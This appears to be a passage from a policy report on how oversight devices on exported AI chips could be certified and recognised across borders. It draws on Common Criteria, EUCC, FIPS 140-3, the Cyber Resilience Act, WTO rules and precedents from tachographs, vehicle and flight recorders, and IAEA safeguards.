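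American courts are no more lenient when foreign law forbids disclosure. The Supreme Court held in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) that a French law against disclosure did not remove a US court's power to order it. Judges weigh factors such as how important the information is, how specific the request is and whether the information is available elsewhere. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt penalties of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korea. The banks had argued that Chinese law required them to use official channels. A company's good faith can still reduce its punishment, so it should ask the host state for permission early and keep the reply.

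The excuse is least useful when the demand is a condition of an export licence. If Chinese or German law prevents the operator from sending the reports, BIS can accept that the operator has done nothing wrong and still refuse to license its next shipment of chips. BIS does not need to take the operator to court or persuade a judge that US interests are more important.

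## Will one country accept another's security certificate for the device?

A country that allows the device into its data centres still has to decide whether to trust it, either by testing it or by relying on tests that another country has certified. Under the largest existing arrangement, 36 countries recognise one another's security certificates, though for most products only up to the second of seven levels. An oversight device would probably need a higher level, because the most likely attacker is the company that owns the chips and can tamper with them in private.

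### What would a certificate have to show?

A useful certificate would have to support three claims: the device does what its designer says, it resists tampering, and it does nothing else.

A laboratory can check a counter's accuracy by running a known calculation and comparing the result with the device's total. To check tamper resistance, its staff attack the device and record how much time, skill and equipment they need. Showing that the device has no hidden functions, such as the backdoor suspected in Nvidia's H20, is much harder. A device might have a hidden shutdown command triggered by a single 128-bit number, and an inspector trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The laboratory therefore needs the design files and source code, along with some evidence that the factory built what the files describe.

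Governments will also care about different claims. A US official mainly wants to know that a Malaysian operator can't falsify the reports. A Malaysian official may be more worried that somebody in the United States can stop the chips.

### How Common Criteria certification works

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluation goes roughly like this.

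1. The designer writes a "security target", which states what the product has to protect, against which threats and with which functions. The designer can base it on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as electronic passports.
2. A licensed laboratory studies the design, tests the functions and looks for ways to break them.
3. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

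The laboratory tests the product against the security target written by its designer. If the target covers the counter but leaves out the licence circuit, the certificate provides no evidence about that circuit. Governments could prevent this by writing a protection profile together, but nobody appears to have published one for AI oversight devices.

Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A separate scale, AVA_VAN 1 to 5, indicates how capable an attacker the product can withstand. Evaluators give points for everything an attack requires. Under the general scoring table, an attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) with specialised equipment (4) scores 14. If no easier attack works, 14 points are enough for AVA_VAN.3, while AVA_VAN.5 needs 25. Difficulty in getting access to the product can add 10 points,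 but a data centre that owns the device has unlimited access, so this factor adds none. Smart cards and sealed devices have their own scoring tables.

### Who accepts the certificate, and up to what level?

The Common Criteria portal lists 18 countries that issue certificates under the recognition arrangement, including the United States, Malaysia, Singapore and France. Another 18, including the UK and Indonesia, accept certificates but do not issue them. China, Taiwan and Brazil are not members. China has adopted the standard as GB/T 18336, so a Chinese laboratory may run similar tests, but the members have not agreed to accept its results.

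According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, the arrangement covers certificates up to EAL2. The limit rises to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of experts writes and the arrangement's management committee endorses. A product that reaches EAL5 without such a profile counts as EAL2 in the other member countries.

EAL2 requires only AVA_VAN.2, which means the device must resist attackers with basic skills and resources. That may be enough between companies that have little reason to cheat each other, but it is too little for a device guarding chips worth millions of dollars to a smuggler. A collaborative profile could raise the level to AVA_VAN.3, but the members would first have to agree on what the device should do.

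Recognition also has a narrow meaning. Malaysia would accept that a foreign laboratory had done its work properly, but could still keep the device out of its data centres. BIS would not have to accept the device as a chip security mechanism either.

### The EU's stricter scheme

The EU has moved Common Criteria certification into its own scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, announced the first certificates that April. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), designers can't certify their own products and must give evaluators the source code where necessary. Certificates at the "substantial" level cover AVA_VAN 1 and 2, and those at the "high" level cover 3 to 5.

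Levels 4 and 5 are normally available only for certain product groups. One is hardware in a "security box", a physical envelope that resists direct attack. The sealed enclosure of the guarantee processor would fit this group quite well. The design that spreads thousands of licence blocks across a chip would not, because the blocks have no single tamper-proof boundary, as Ansari points out. A national authority might have to approve an exception.

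Every product sold under an EUCC certificate must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. This requirement suits a passport chip better than a device whose rules change. Loading a new licence file doesn't alter the product, but new firmware every three months would produce 20 versions over five years, the usual maximum life of a certificate. The designer could certify a small fixed core and leave out the changeable rules, but those may be what the host state most wants checked.

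A non-EU country must conclude an agreement with the EU for its certificates to be recognised under this scheme. The country needs an independent public authority that can investigate and punish violations. For the "high" level, it must also let foreign experts assess its certifiers, as EU countries do with one another. The United States would have to accept this before the EU recognised an American certificate at the level an oversight device probably needs.

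A proposed EU reform would provide for international recognition based on equivalence, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation* explains that the reform would also let the Commission label some countries high-risk and effectively exclude their suppliers from cybersecurity standards work and public procurement. The reform could therefore help Singapore but make recognition of Chinese suppliers' products less likely.

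The EUCC has also complicated the 36-country arrangement, which relies on governments to issue certificates or supervise those who do. FMV, the defence agency that runs Sweden's certification body, says that EU countries' national bodies are not allowed to issue new certificates after 27 February 2026 and that private certifiers are taking over. The arrangement's management committee has created procedures for private certifiers to put the arrangement's mark on EUCC certificates.

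### What does FIPS 140-3 add?

The United States and Canada jointly validate cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and create signatures, under the FIPS 140-3 standard. Accredited laboratories test them at four security levels. At Level 3, for example, a module has to erase its unprotected secret keys if someone opens its cover. US federal agencies generally have to use validated modules when they protect sensitive unclassified information with cryptography.

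Validation would be good evidence that a device protects its signing key, but not that its counter works. A FIPS validation can't replace a Common Criteria certificate, or vice versa. A designer who needs both can reuse some evidence but has to go through both procedures.

### Which class would the device fall into under the Cyber Resilience Act?

Common Criteria certification is often voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make some kind of security assessment compulsory for most hardware and software that can connect to a network. Most of the Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026).

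The Act covers products that companies supply on the EU market. It does not cover the chips in Malaysia, even though they serve EU users. If the operator bought the same rack for Frankfurt, the Act would apply.

The assessment depends on the product's class, which depends on its "core functionality". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which contains an operating system but does not count as one. The regulation's class descriptions don't mention AI chips or graphics processors. The table applies these descriptions to four ways of selling an oversight device.

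| Product | Likely class | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI server with the device inside | Ordinary | By the manufacturer |
| AI chip with functions that secure other products | Ordinary, or arguably important, class I | By the manufacturer; in class I, only if it follows suitable standards or certification schemes |
| Separate tamper-resistant processor, AVA_VAN 2 or 3 | Important, class II | Always involves a third party |
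| Separate secure processor at AVA_VAN 4 or 5, or a sealed security enclosure | Critical | Involves a third party; the Commission may require an EU certificate |

A security chip sold separately could therefore need outside assessment even if a server containing the same chip does not. The server's manufacturer would still have to consider the chip's security as part of the server's overall security. A guarantee processor sealed in an enclosure with an AI chip is harder to classify, because somebody would have to decide whether the enclosure's core function is security or computing.

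Standards will determine how much outside testing class I products need under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The first standard to support the Act appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Can a remote function meet the Act's requirements?

Several of the Act's security requirements fit awkwardly with a device that works against its owner's wishes:

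- The product must protect commands and programs against changes "not authorised by the user". An operator may have authorised future rule changes in its contract, but the designer would have trouble relying on that if the operator objected to a particular change.
- It may process only the data necessary for its intended purpose. The manufacturer defines that purpose, so it could include location verification, but the manufacturer would have to disclose this to customers.
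- It must protect the availability of essential functions. An expiring licence deliberately takes them away, so a long grace period would make the device easier to defend.
- It must record relevant internal activity and give the user a way to opt out. A counter that the operator can switch off is little use for oversight.

These requirements apply where relevant to the product, after the manufacturer has assessed its risks. A manufacturer can explain in its documentation why one of them doesn't apply. The Act mentions conflicting requirements in other EU laws as a possible reason, but gives no similar example for foreign laws. A US designer could argue that American law requires the remote function, but an EU authority could object to the function for that very reason.

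EU authorities may also consider the laws that govern the manufacturer, including foreign laws that allow arbitrary access to company data. They can order changes even to a compliant product if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk. No authority has applied these provisions to an oversight device.

The Act also allows mutual recognition agreements (Springlex, *Article 34 Mutual recognition agreements*, 2024). According to its preamble, each side in such an agreement normally accepts the other's laboratories, but those laboratories test against the importing side's law. An American laboratory could thus confirm that a chip meets EU rules, which would save a second test in Europe. The EU would not have to treat compliance with the Chip Security Act as equivalent.

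### Does mandatory tracking make chips less secure?

A device could also pass its tests and still make the world's AI chips easier to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, made this objection to the original Chip Security Act. A flaw in the tracking mechanism could remain in old chips for years, and an attacker who found it might learn where sensitive computers are, because American government agencies and allies use the same chips as everyone else. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker might shut those computers down.

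Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that making chips "call home" would create a global record of sensitive locations. Hoefer thinks better checks on customers and resellers would catch more smugglers.

The Center cites a flaw that Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, found in the Clipper chip in 1994. Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while locking officials out. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to recognise the data field that gave officials access, so a user could get a fake field accepted after about 65,000 tries. The Center describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the government's back door, but Blaze's finding was closer to the opposite. Clipper is better evidence that owners can evade a mandated feature than that outsiders can hijack one.

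The objection, like Nvidia's argument against kill switches, is much weaker for location reports than for remote shutdown. The Center also worries that tracking would slow chips down, but a daily signature that takes 5 milliseconds uses less than a ten-millionth of a chip's time. A guarantee processor that handles all of a chip's traffic could slow it far more, and Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed by how much.

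An expiring licence also depends on a valuable key, but the risks differ from those of a remote shutdown. A thief with the licence key could renew licences for smugglers. If the issuer lost its only copy, it could not renew any licences, and every honest data centre could have to stop running. Certification can test how well a device protects a key, but it does not make a single key less valuable to a thief.

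Leaking locations is harmful even without a shutdown function. Keeping the raw reports in the host state would reduce the harm. So would using inspections for military sites, which the June 2026 version of the Act would permit if Commerce agreed. The Cyber Resilience Act will help with old flaws in chips sold in the EU, because manufacturers will generally have to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years.

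### Do trade rules require a country to accept foreign tests?

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade mainly limits the rules importing countries can set. If Malaysia required security certificates for AI chips, it would have to treat similar American, Chinese and Malaysian chips alike. It would normally have to base the requirements on relevant international standards and tell other members about them before adopting them. It also could not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, though national security counts as one.

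Article 6 of the agreement requires members to accept other countries' test results only "whenever possible", and only if they are satisfied that those results offer equivalent assurance. Malaysia could therefore refuse a certificate from a foreign laboratory whose competence it doubted.

Diplomatic pressure can narrow a country's certification requirement. In 2008 China announced compulsory certification for 13 types of information security products, and foreign companies feared having to disclose their source code. After the United States, the EU and Japan objected, China postponed the rule and limited it to government purchases. Foreign suppliers could therefore still sell to private Chinese customers without the certificate.

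These rules are a poor fit for a US requirement that exported chips contain a device, because that requirement restricts exports rather than keeping foreign goods out. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade is more relevant, since it prohibits most export restrictions other than duties and taxes. The United States would invoke the security exception in Article XXI, which covers action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as supplying armed forces or an emergency in international relations.

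The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether the WTO's security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 other panels rejected the US security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of its members. If Malaysia won a case against the device, the United States could stall that ruling by appealing it too.

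### Tracing one device through the schemes

Suppose the designer in the example deployment puts the device on a separate security chip beside each AI chip. The designer might not start with the US Common Criteria scheme, because it normally certifies only products that follow a protection profile it has approved. Instead, the designer gets an EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.5 from a French certifier, after evaluators inspect the factory in Taiwan. The certificate also carries the mark of the 36-country arrangement.

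| Place | What the certificate achieves | What someone may have to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Recognition at EAL2 | Tests against stronger attackers |
| United States | Recognition at EAL2 | Cryptographic tests under FIPS 140-3 for federal use; anything else BIS asks for |
| France and the rest of the EU | Recognition at AVA_VAN.5 | If the device goes on sale there, any Cyber Resilience Act checks the certificate doesn't cover |
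| Taiwan | No formal recognition | Possibly the whole evaluation, if Taiwan wants to use the device itself |
| Brazil | No formal recognition | Whatever a Brazilian regulator asks for |
| Shanghai, if the rack moves there | No formal recognition | Probably everything, perhaps with Chinese cryptographic algorithms |

Malaysia could rely on the French evaluators' work for everything except hidden functions, and ask one of its own licensed laboratories to search for those. The laboratory would need the design files, and the designer might need a US export licence to supply them.

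None of these certificates shows that the operator installed the device correctly. A genuine counter connected to the wrong AI chip would produce authentic signatures on useless readings. EUCC laboratories can evaluate a larger product by building on the certificate of a component inside it, so the server's manufacturer could have the connection certified too. Someone would still have to visit the data centre to check that the servers there are the certified ones.

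### Would an open design remove the need to trust a foreign laboratory?

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the security circuit that the rest of a system relies on. Google started OpenTitan, which the non-profit lowRISC now manages. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra. Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers recommend using such designs for the guarantee processor.

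Anyone can study an open design, so a Malaysian or Chinese laboratory could check it for a hidden command without relying on a French evaluator or asking the designer for secret files. Because the files are public, sharing them probably wouldn't require a US export licence.

The laboratory would find it harder to confirm that the chip in the cabinet matches its design than to check the software. For software, it can compile the published code and compare digital fingerprints. For a chip, it has to remove the layers one by one and photograph them under an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. German researchers tried this in 2023 on four chips with features between 28 and 90 nanometres, and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, and leading AI chips use much newer manufacturing processes.

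Sampling makes destructive inspection affordable for some devices. If 1% of a large shipment contained altered chips, examining 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the microscope reveals every alteration. At $30,000 each, 300 AI chips would cost $9 million. A separate security chip made with an older process would be much cheaper to destroy and easier to photograph, which is a good reason to keep the oversight functions out of the AI chip.

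An open design can also lose points in a Common Criteria evaluation. Under the general table, an attack scores 11 extra points if it requires the designer's most closely guarded information. With those points, the expert's attack described earlier would score 25 instead of 14, enough for AVA_VAN.5. Publishing the design removes them, though it also helps friendly researchers find flaws before an attacker does.

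Openness also usually covers only part of the system. Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip, and the rest of that chip can remain secret. An open design does not determine who holds the keys that sign the firmware. A Malaysian laboratory could read every line of the design and find that the device will run any firmware the US designer signs.

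## How have other industries made monitoring devices valid across borders?

Lorries, cars and aircraft already carry recorders that foreign officials rely on. Four of these systems show how governments have decided who approves a device and who may read its data, including when they don't fully trust one another's tests.

| Device | Who requires it | Who approves it | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
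| Digital tachograph in lorries | The EU and members of the AETR, a road transport treaty | One national authority, for the whole EU | Roadside inspectors; the haulage company |
| Recorder for automated driving | Countries that apply UN Regulation 157 | One national authority, for all those countries | Whoever national law allows |
| Electronic logging device in lorries | The United States and Canada, separately | The supplier in the United States; an independent body in Canada | Roadside inspectors; the haulage company |
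| Flight recorder | States, under standards based on the Chicago Convention | National aviation authorities | Accident investigators; the airline, for routine flight data |

### The tachograph and its chain of keys

A tachograph records a lorry's speed and distance and its driver's working time, so that inspectors can check whether the driver has taken the required breaks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* requires tachographs in most heavy lorries and coaches registered in the EU. The AETR, a 1970 treaty on the working hours of international crews, extends similar requirements to countries such as Türkiye, Ukraine and Russia. New vehicles have needed a digital tachograph since 2006 in the EU and since 2010 in the treaty's other member countries.

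A manufacturer applies for approval in only one EU country. It needs three certificates:

- a security certificate from a certification body that the Commission recognises;
- a functionality certificate from the national approval authority;
- an interoperability certificate from a single laboratory under the Commission's responsibility, which checks that the device works with everyone else's equipment.

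Tachograph security tests go up to AVA_VAN.5, the highest Common Criteria level for resisting attackers. Once one EU country has approved a tachograph, the others may not refuse to register a vehicle because of it, as long as the device has its approval mark and a plaque certifying its installation. A recital on EUR-Lex advises the Commission not to recognise a certification body for this purpose unless its security evaluations meet equivalent conditions.

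A French inspector who stops a Dutch lorry also needs to know that its records are genuine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) provides three levels of cryptographic keys for checking this.

1. A European root authority generates a key pair and uses the private key to sign each country's public key.
2. The Dutch authority uses its own private key to sign the public key of each Dutch tachograph and driver card.
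3. The tachograph signs the records that the inspector downloads.

The inspector's equipment checks these signatures in reverse order, ending with the European public key, which it already holds. France doesn't need a separate arrangement with the manufacturer or with each of the other countries. According to *Appendix 11*, manufacturers may put the keys into the devices, but a national authority has to certify the keys.

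The Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the European Root Certification Authority (ERCA) under the *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy* (Bishop and Nordvik). Each country writes its own policy for handling keys and submits it for review. In a 2025 letter, *Approval NL Policy digital and smart tachographs*, ERCA informed the Netherlands that its latest version had passed and that ERCA was ready to provide services. ERCA also certifies keys for AETR members outside the EU, so Türkiye needs certification from a Commission laboratory to issue devices that other countries will accept.

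Signing a country's key doesn't give the root authority copies of anyone's driving records, or any way to stop a lorry. The authority could still do a lot of damage by refusing to sign a country's next key, or by signing one for an impostor, whose fake tachographs would then pass every check.

The same division would suit AI chips better than letting the US designer hold every key. An international root authority could certify a Malaysian authority, which would certify the devices in Malaysian data centres. Regulators in other countries could then check the devices' reports without asking the designer. The designer would still control the firmware, unless the rules required a second signature on each update.

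### How drivers cheat, and what inspectors can do about it

The easiest attacks on a tachograph falsify its data before it signs them. A magnet on the motion sensor can make a moving lorry appear parked, and the tachograph will then put a valid signature on a false record. Newer models compare the sensor's data with a second source, such as satellite positioning, and log a "vehicle motion conflict" if the two do not match. An AI monitoring device would need a similar check, such as comparing its readings with the data centre's electricity use.

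The EU relies heavily on people as well. Approved workshops seal the tachograph's connections and inspect it at least every two years. Authorities must carry out unannounced audits of at least 10% of workshops and fitters each year. If they picked 10% at random each year, a dishonest workshop would have a 59% chance of avoiding an unannounced audit for five years. Official infringement statistics count only the cheating that inspectors find, so they don't show how common cheating is.

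Newer tachographs can also send data to roadside equipment while the lorry is moving. Inspectors receive a short list of warning signs, such as an attempted security breach or driving without a valid card. They must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests manipulation or misuse. The law forbids automatic fines, and inspectors must stop and check the lorry before taking further action. Requiring an inspection before any penalty would also be sensible for location checks on AI chips, since most alarms will be false if smuggling is rare.

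The driver's card is the closest thing in this system to an expiring licence. It is valid for at most five years, and the rules protect its holder in several ways:

- If the driver applies at least 15 working days before the card expires, the authority must supply the new one in time.
- A driver whose card breaks or goes missing may drive without it for up to 15 days, or longer if necessary to get the vehicle back to base.
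- Authorities may withdraw a valid card only if somebody has falsified it, obtained it by fraud or used another person's card.
- An authority that withdraws another country's card must return it to that country and explain why.

The Singaporean operator in the example deployment could reasonably ask for the same terms from whoever signs its licence files. The limited grounds for withdrawal would be the most valuable of these terms, and probably the hardest to get from a government that wants to use the licence as leverage.

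EU countries also have a way to settle disagreements about the device itself. If Germany finds a general defect in a tachograph that Italy approved, Germany can immediately forbid companies to put more of them on the German market. The two countries then have four months to reach an agreement. If they fail, the Commission has six months to decide. The process can take ten months, which is slow, but it ends in a decision. No institution has comparable authority over the United States and Malaysia.

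### Recorders for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which can, within limits, steer a car and control its speed on motorways while the driver remains available to take over. The car must have a recorder that logs when the system starts and stops, when it signals the driver to take over, and any emergency manoeuvre or detected collision. Each entry is timestamped, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. The records must survive a crash and resist tampering.

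Unlike a tachograph, this recorder can affect what the machine does. The driver can't activate the system unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a journey, the car signals the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. An AI chip with a broken counter could likewise warn its operator and allow time to move the work elsewhere. But Regulation 157 gives foreign officials no way to trigger the car's stop.

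Approval depends on a 1958 treaty (current text in United Nations, 2016). A country that applies a UN Regulation must accept approvals that other members grant under that Regulation "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". It can keep its national rules, but must accept a UN approval as an alternative to meeting them.

The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply Regulation 157, including Malaysia, the EU, Russia and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. If a German authority approves a system under the regulation, Malaysia has already agreed not to demand its own tests. Carmakers have offered the system on only a few models, so it may not be in use in all 57 places.

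Any country applying the regulation can check another's work by asking for the information behind its decision to grant, refuse or withdraw an approval. The approving authority must also check that the manufacturer can keep making products identical to the one it tested, and can ask its counterpart in another member country to assess a factory. For AI chips, that factory would probably be in Taiwan, which is not a party to the 1958 treaty, so a similar arrangement would need another way to include Taiwanese inspectors.

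If an approved product turns out not to meet the technical requirements, the country that approved it has three months to get it fixed or withdraw the approval. That country can extend the deadline to six months if no other country applying the regulation objects. Meanwhile, other countries may ban the product's sale and use after considering how serious the problem is. Disputes about the treaty can go to binding arbitration, though a country may opt out when it joins. A separate negotiation procedure covers disputes about the technical regulations.

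A car's approval is valid across borders, but the rules on reading its recorder vary by country because Regulation 157 leaves access to national law. OICA, the carmakers' international association, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) about the lack of common rules for retrieving the data, and objected that some countries wanted the recorder to store extra information, such as location. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the recorder keeps it in the UK.

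The same gap could arise with AI devices. France might accept a Malaysian certificate for a counter but still have no right to see the counter's readings. An agreement on certificates would therefore also need to cover access to data.

### New UN rules, and why the United States is outside the 1958 treaty

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for fully automated driving, which also require a recorder. The rules come in two versions, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. One is a UN Regulation under the 1958 treaty, and the other is a "global technical regulation" under a 1998 agreement that doesn't oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

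The UN Regulation on driverless vehicles will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), which was too early for the UN Regulation.

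The United States has joined only the 1998 agreement. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so other countries normally have no government approval to recognise. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each member starts its own process for adopting all or part of a global regulation. A member that decides it can't adopt the regulation must give its reasons in writing. NHTSA can exempt vehicles that don't meet existing US standards, and the first exemption for an American-built automated vehicle went to Zoox.

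China's representative welcomed the global draft in January but said China's own regulation would build on it with more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The United States and China have therefore both supported a common technical text without agreeing to accept each other's approvals.

This looks like a more realistic starting point for AI devices than mutual recognition between the two countries. They could agree on what a computation counter must measure and how accurately, then each run its own tests. The designer would still pay for two evaluations but might be able to sell the same product in both countries. Smaller countries with no laboratory able to test AI chips could go further and rely on approvals from countries that have one. Australia, for example, belongs to the 1958 treaty without issuing any approvals of its own.

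### Why an American logging device may not be valid in Canada

Most long-distance lorries in the United States have had to carry an electronic logging device since December 2017. The device connects to the engine and records when the lorry moves, which makes it much harder to invent a rest break than with a paper logbook. Inspectors found an hours-of-service violation in 0.64% of driver inspections in May 2018, down from 1.31% a year earlier, according to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Compliance probably improved, though a driver who successfully falsified a log would also count as compliant.

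The supplier certifies that its own device meets the standard and registers it with FMCSA. The agency has removed many devices from its list after finding that they did not comply, and usually gives haulage companies up to 60 days to replace them. In December 2025 it announced that it would vet suppliers more strictly before listing their devices.

Canada based much of its technical standard on the American one, but decided not to rely on suppliers' own word.

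| | United States | Canada (federal rules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory since | December 2017 | June 2021, with full enforcement from January 2023 |
| Who certifies the device | Its supplier | An independent body accredited by the transport minister |
| Usual time to repair a faulty device | 8 days | 14 days |
| Usual daily driving limit | 11 hours | 13 hours |

An American lorry travelling to Toronto needs a device on Canada's list of certified devices, even if its existing device has worked well at home. The supplier of a Canadian-certified device still has to register it in the United States, but can certify it there without another independent test. A supplier can therefore design one product for both standards, pay for the Canadian tests and sell it in both countries. This gives haulage companies most of the benefit of mutual recognition, although neither government has granted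 it.

The main obstacle is that Canada would have to accept a supplier's assurance where its own law requires an independent test. The different driving limits are a smaller problem, because the device can switch between the two countries' rules.

The EU and the United States could end up in a similar position over AI devices. The EU's Common Criteria scheme rules out self-certification, whereas the final US rules on chips may accept some companies' own statements. A European regulator would have little reason to treat those statements as equivalent to a European certificate. A US designer could solve this by getting the European certificate, just as logging device suppliers get the Canadian one.

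### Who reads a flight recorder after a crash?

Large airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), created by the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets the standards for both. Its 193 member countries must recognise the airworthiness certificates of aircraft registered in other member countries if the certificates were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum standards. A Malaysian airliner can therefore land in Paris without French officials testing its recorders. A country that departs from an ICAO standard must notify ICAO.

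Annex 13 to the Convention sets the rules for reading the recorders. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation but can delegate this to another country. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage and take part in reading the recorders. If the leading country lacks a suitable laboratory, it can use one abroad.

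These rules have produced some cooperation even between hostile governments. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran led the investigation. It initially refused to hand the recorders to Boeing or the United States, but they were damaged and it did not have the equipment to read them. French investigators downloaded the data in Paris that July, with representatives of several countries present.

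China also accepted American help after a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, and the recorders went to a US government laboratory in Washington. But China kept control of the investigation, and taking part in a readout doesn't give a country the right to publish what it learns. Three years later, China had still not published a final report.

The other participants can't overrule the leading country's conclusions either. They can comment on the draft report and ask the leading country to attach any comments it doesn't accept. After Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, US and French investigators disagreed with parts of it and published their comments separately.

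In the example deployment, a similar rule would let Malaysia lead an investigation into a tampered device or a wrongful shutdown. The United States could send a representative as the country of design, Taiwan as the place of manufacture and Singapore as the operator's home. France would have a claim to attend because its developer lost the computing time. Everyone would know in advance who may see the readings, so they would not have to settle this after a shutdown.

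The flight recorder would be a poor model for routine oversight. Accident investigators open a recorder after something has gone wrong, and Annex 13 says the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. It also restricts the use of cockpit recordings for other purposes. Export control officials want to find and punish smugglers, so an operator with something to hide would have much less reason to cooperate.

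### Do lorries and aircraft resemble AI chips closely enough?

All four devices mainly record. When one fails, it usually has to be repaired by a deadline. Even a failure of the automated-driving recorder only disables a function that the driver can do without. None of the systems lets an official in one country stop a machine in another, whether by remote control or by refusing to sign a file. They are therefore good precedents for a computation counter or signed reports, but offer almost no support for an expiring licence controlled from abroad.

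Owners of lorries and aircraft also have a strong incentive to accept foreign rules because they want to enter foreign territory. German police can stop a Turkish lorry on a German road if it has no valid tachograph. But the chips in the example stay in Malaysia, so neither the United States nor the EU can stop them at its border. The United States can still refuse to license the next shipment, and the EU can restrict the French developer's model. An operator that already has all the chips it needs would be particularly hard to influence with such measures.

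Cheating is also worth far more with AI chips than with tachographs. A driver who defeats a tachograph gains some extra hours at the wheel. Someone who secretly diverts 10,000 AI chips gains control of $300 million worth of hardware, at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. That much money would justify attacks on the device that no haulage company would consider. The chips also run behind locked doors, whereas anyone can see that a lorry is moving.

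Rival states have cooperated on monitoring devices in other industries. The Soviet Union joined the AETR in 1978, Russia and Ukraine both apply Regulation 157, and China let American investigators help with its recorders. But a driver's rest breaks reveal nothing about the balance of power, and a crash investigation is a single event. Continuous reports on a country's AI chips could show how much computing power it has and when it is using it. The equipment that international inspectors use at nuclear sites is a closer precedent in this respect.

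The road and aviation devices also had a clear purpose before governments agreed on the hardware. Tachographs and logging devices are used to check compliance with limits on driving hours, and flight recorders help investigators explain crashes. AI training has no comparable international limit that a counter could be used to check. Developers are free to exceed the EU and California thresholds, which only trigger extra duties.

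## What would a treaty have to settle?

A treaty on AI chips would need to set a verifiable limit, such as a cap on the computation in one training run. It would also have to settle who may put oversight devices in a host state's data centres, who owns the devices, and what happens when one reports a problem. Governments have already answered such questions for nuclear material in their agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting the material to weapons.

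### How nuclear agreements authorise seals, cameras and data links

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards. Each country signs its own agreement with the IAEA, based on a model text from the early 1970s. Under that text, the "exclusive purpose" of safeguards is to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons or other nuclear explosives.

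The agreement lets inspectors take their own measurements and use the agency's instruments and cameras. They may attach seals only if the country has agreed and the "subsidiary arrangements", which set out the detailed procedures, provide for them. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model dates from 1997, gives the clearest permission for sending data to Vienna automatically. A country that adopts it must allow unattended transmission from the agency's devices, with due regard for commercial secrets.

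The equipment can be simple. Around 2006 the agency had some 30,000 passive seals, which need no power, in the field. One common type is a metal cap with a random pattern of marks inside. The agency photographs the pattern before the seal is used, and an inspector later brings the seal back to be compared with the photograph. A forger would have to copy a pattern that nobody can see without opening the seal.

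The agency normally owns its seals and cameras, though it shares some instruments with other inspectorates. In countries that have accepted its standard immunities, officials may not search or seize its property, and its archives are inviolable. A similar rule would normally prevent a US court from obtaining the device reports in the example deployment. If an international inspectorate owned the devices in Malaysia and received their reports, the US designer would have no copy for the court to demand, and the court normally couldn't order the inspectorate to produce its own.

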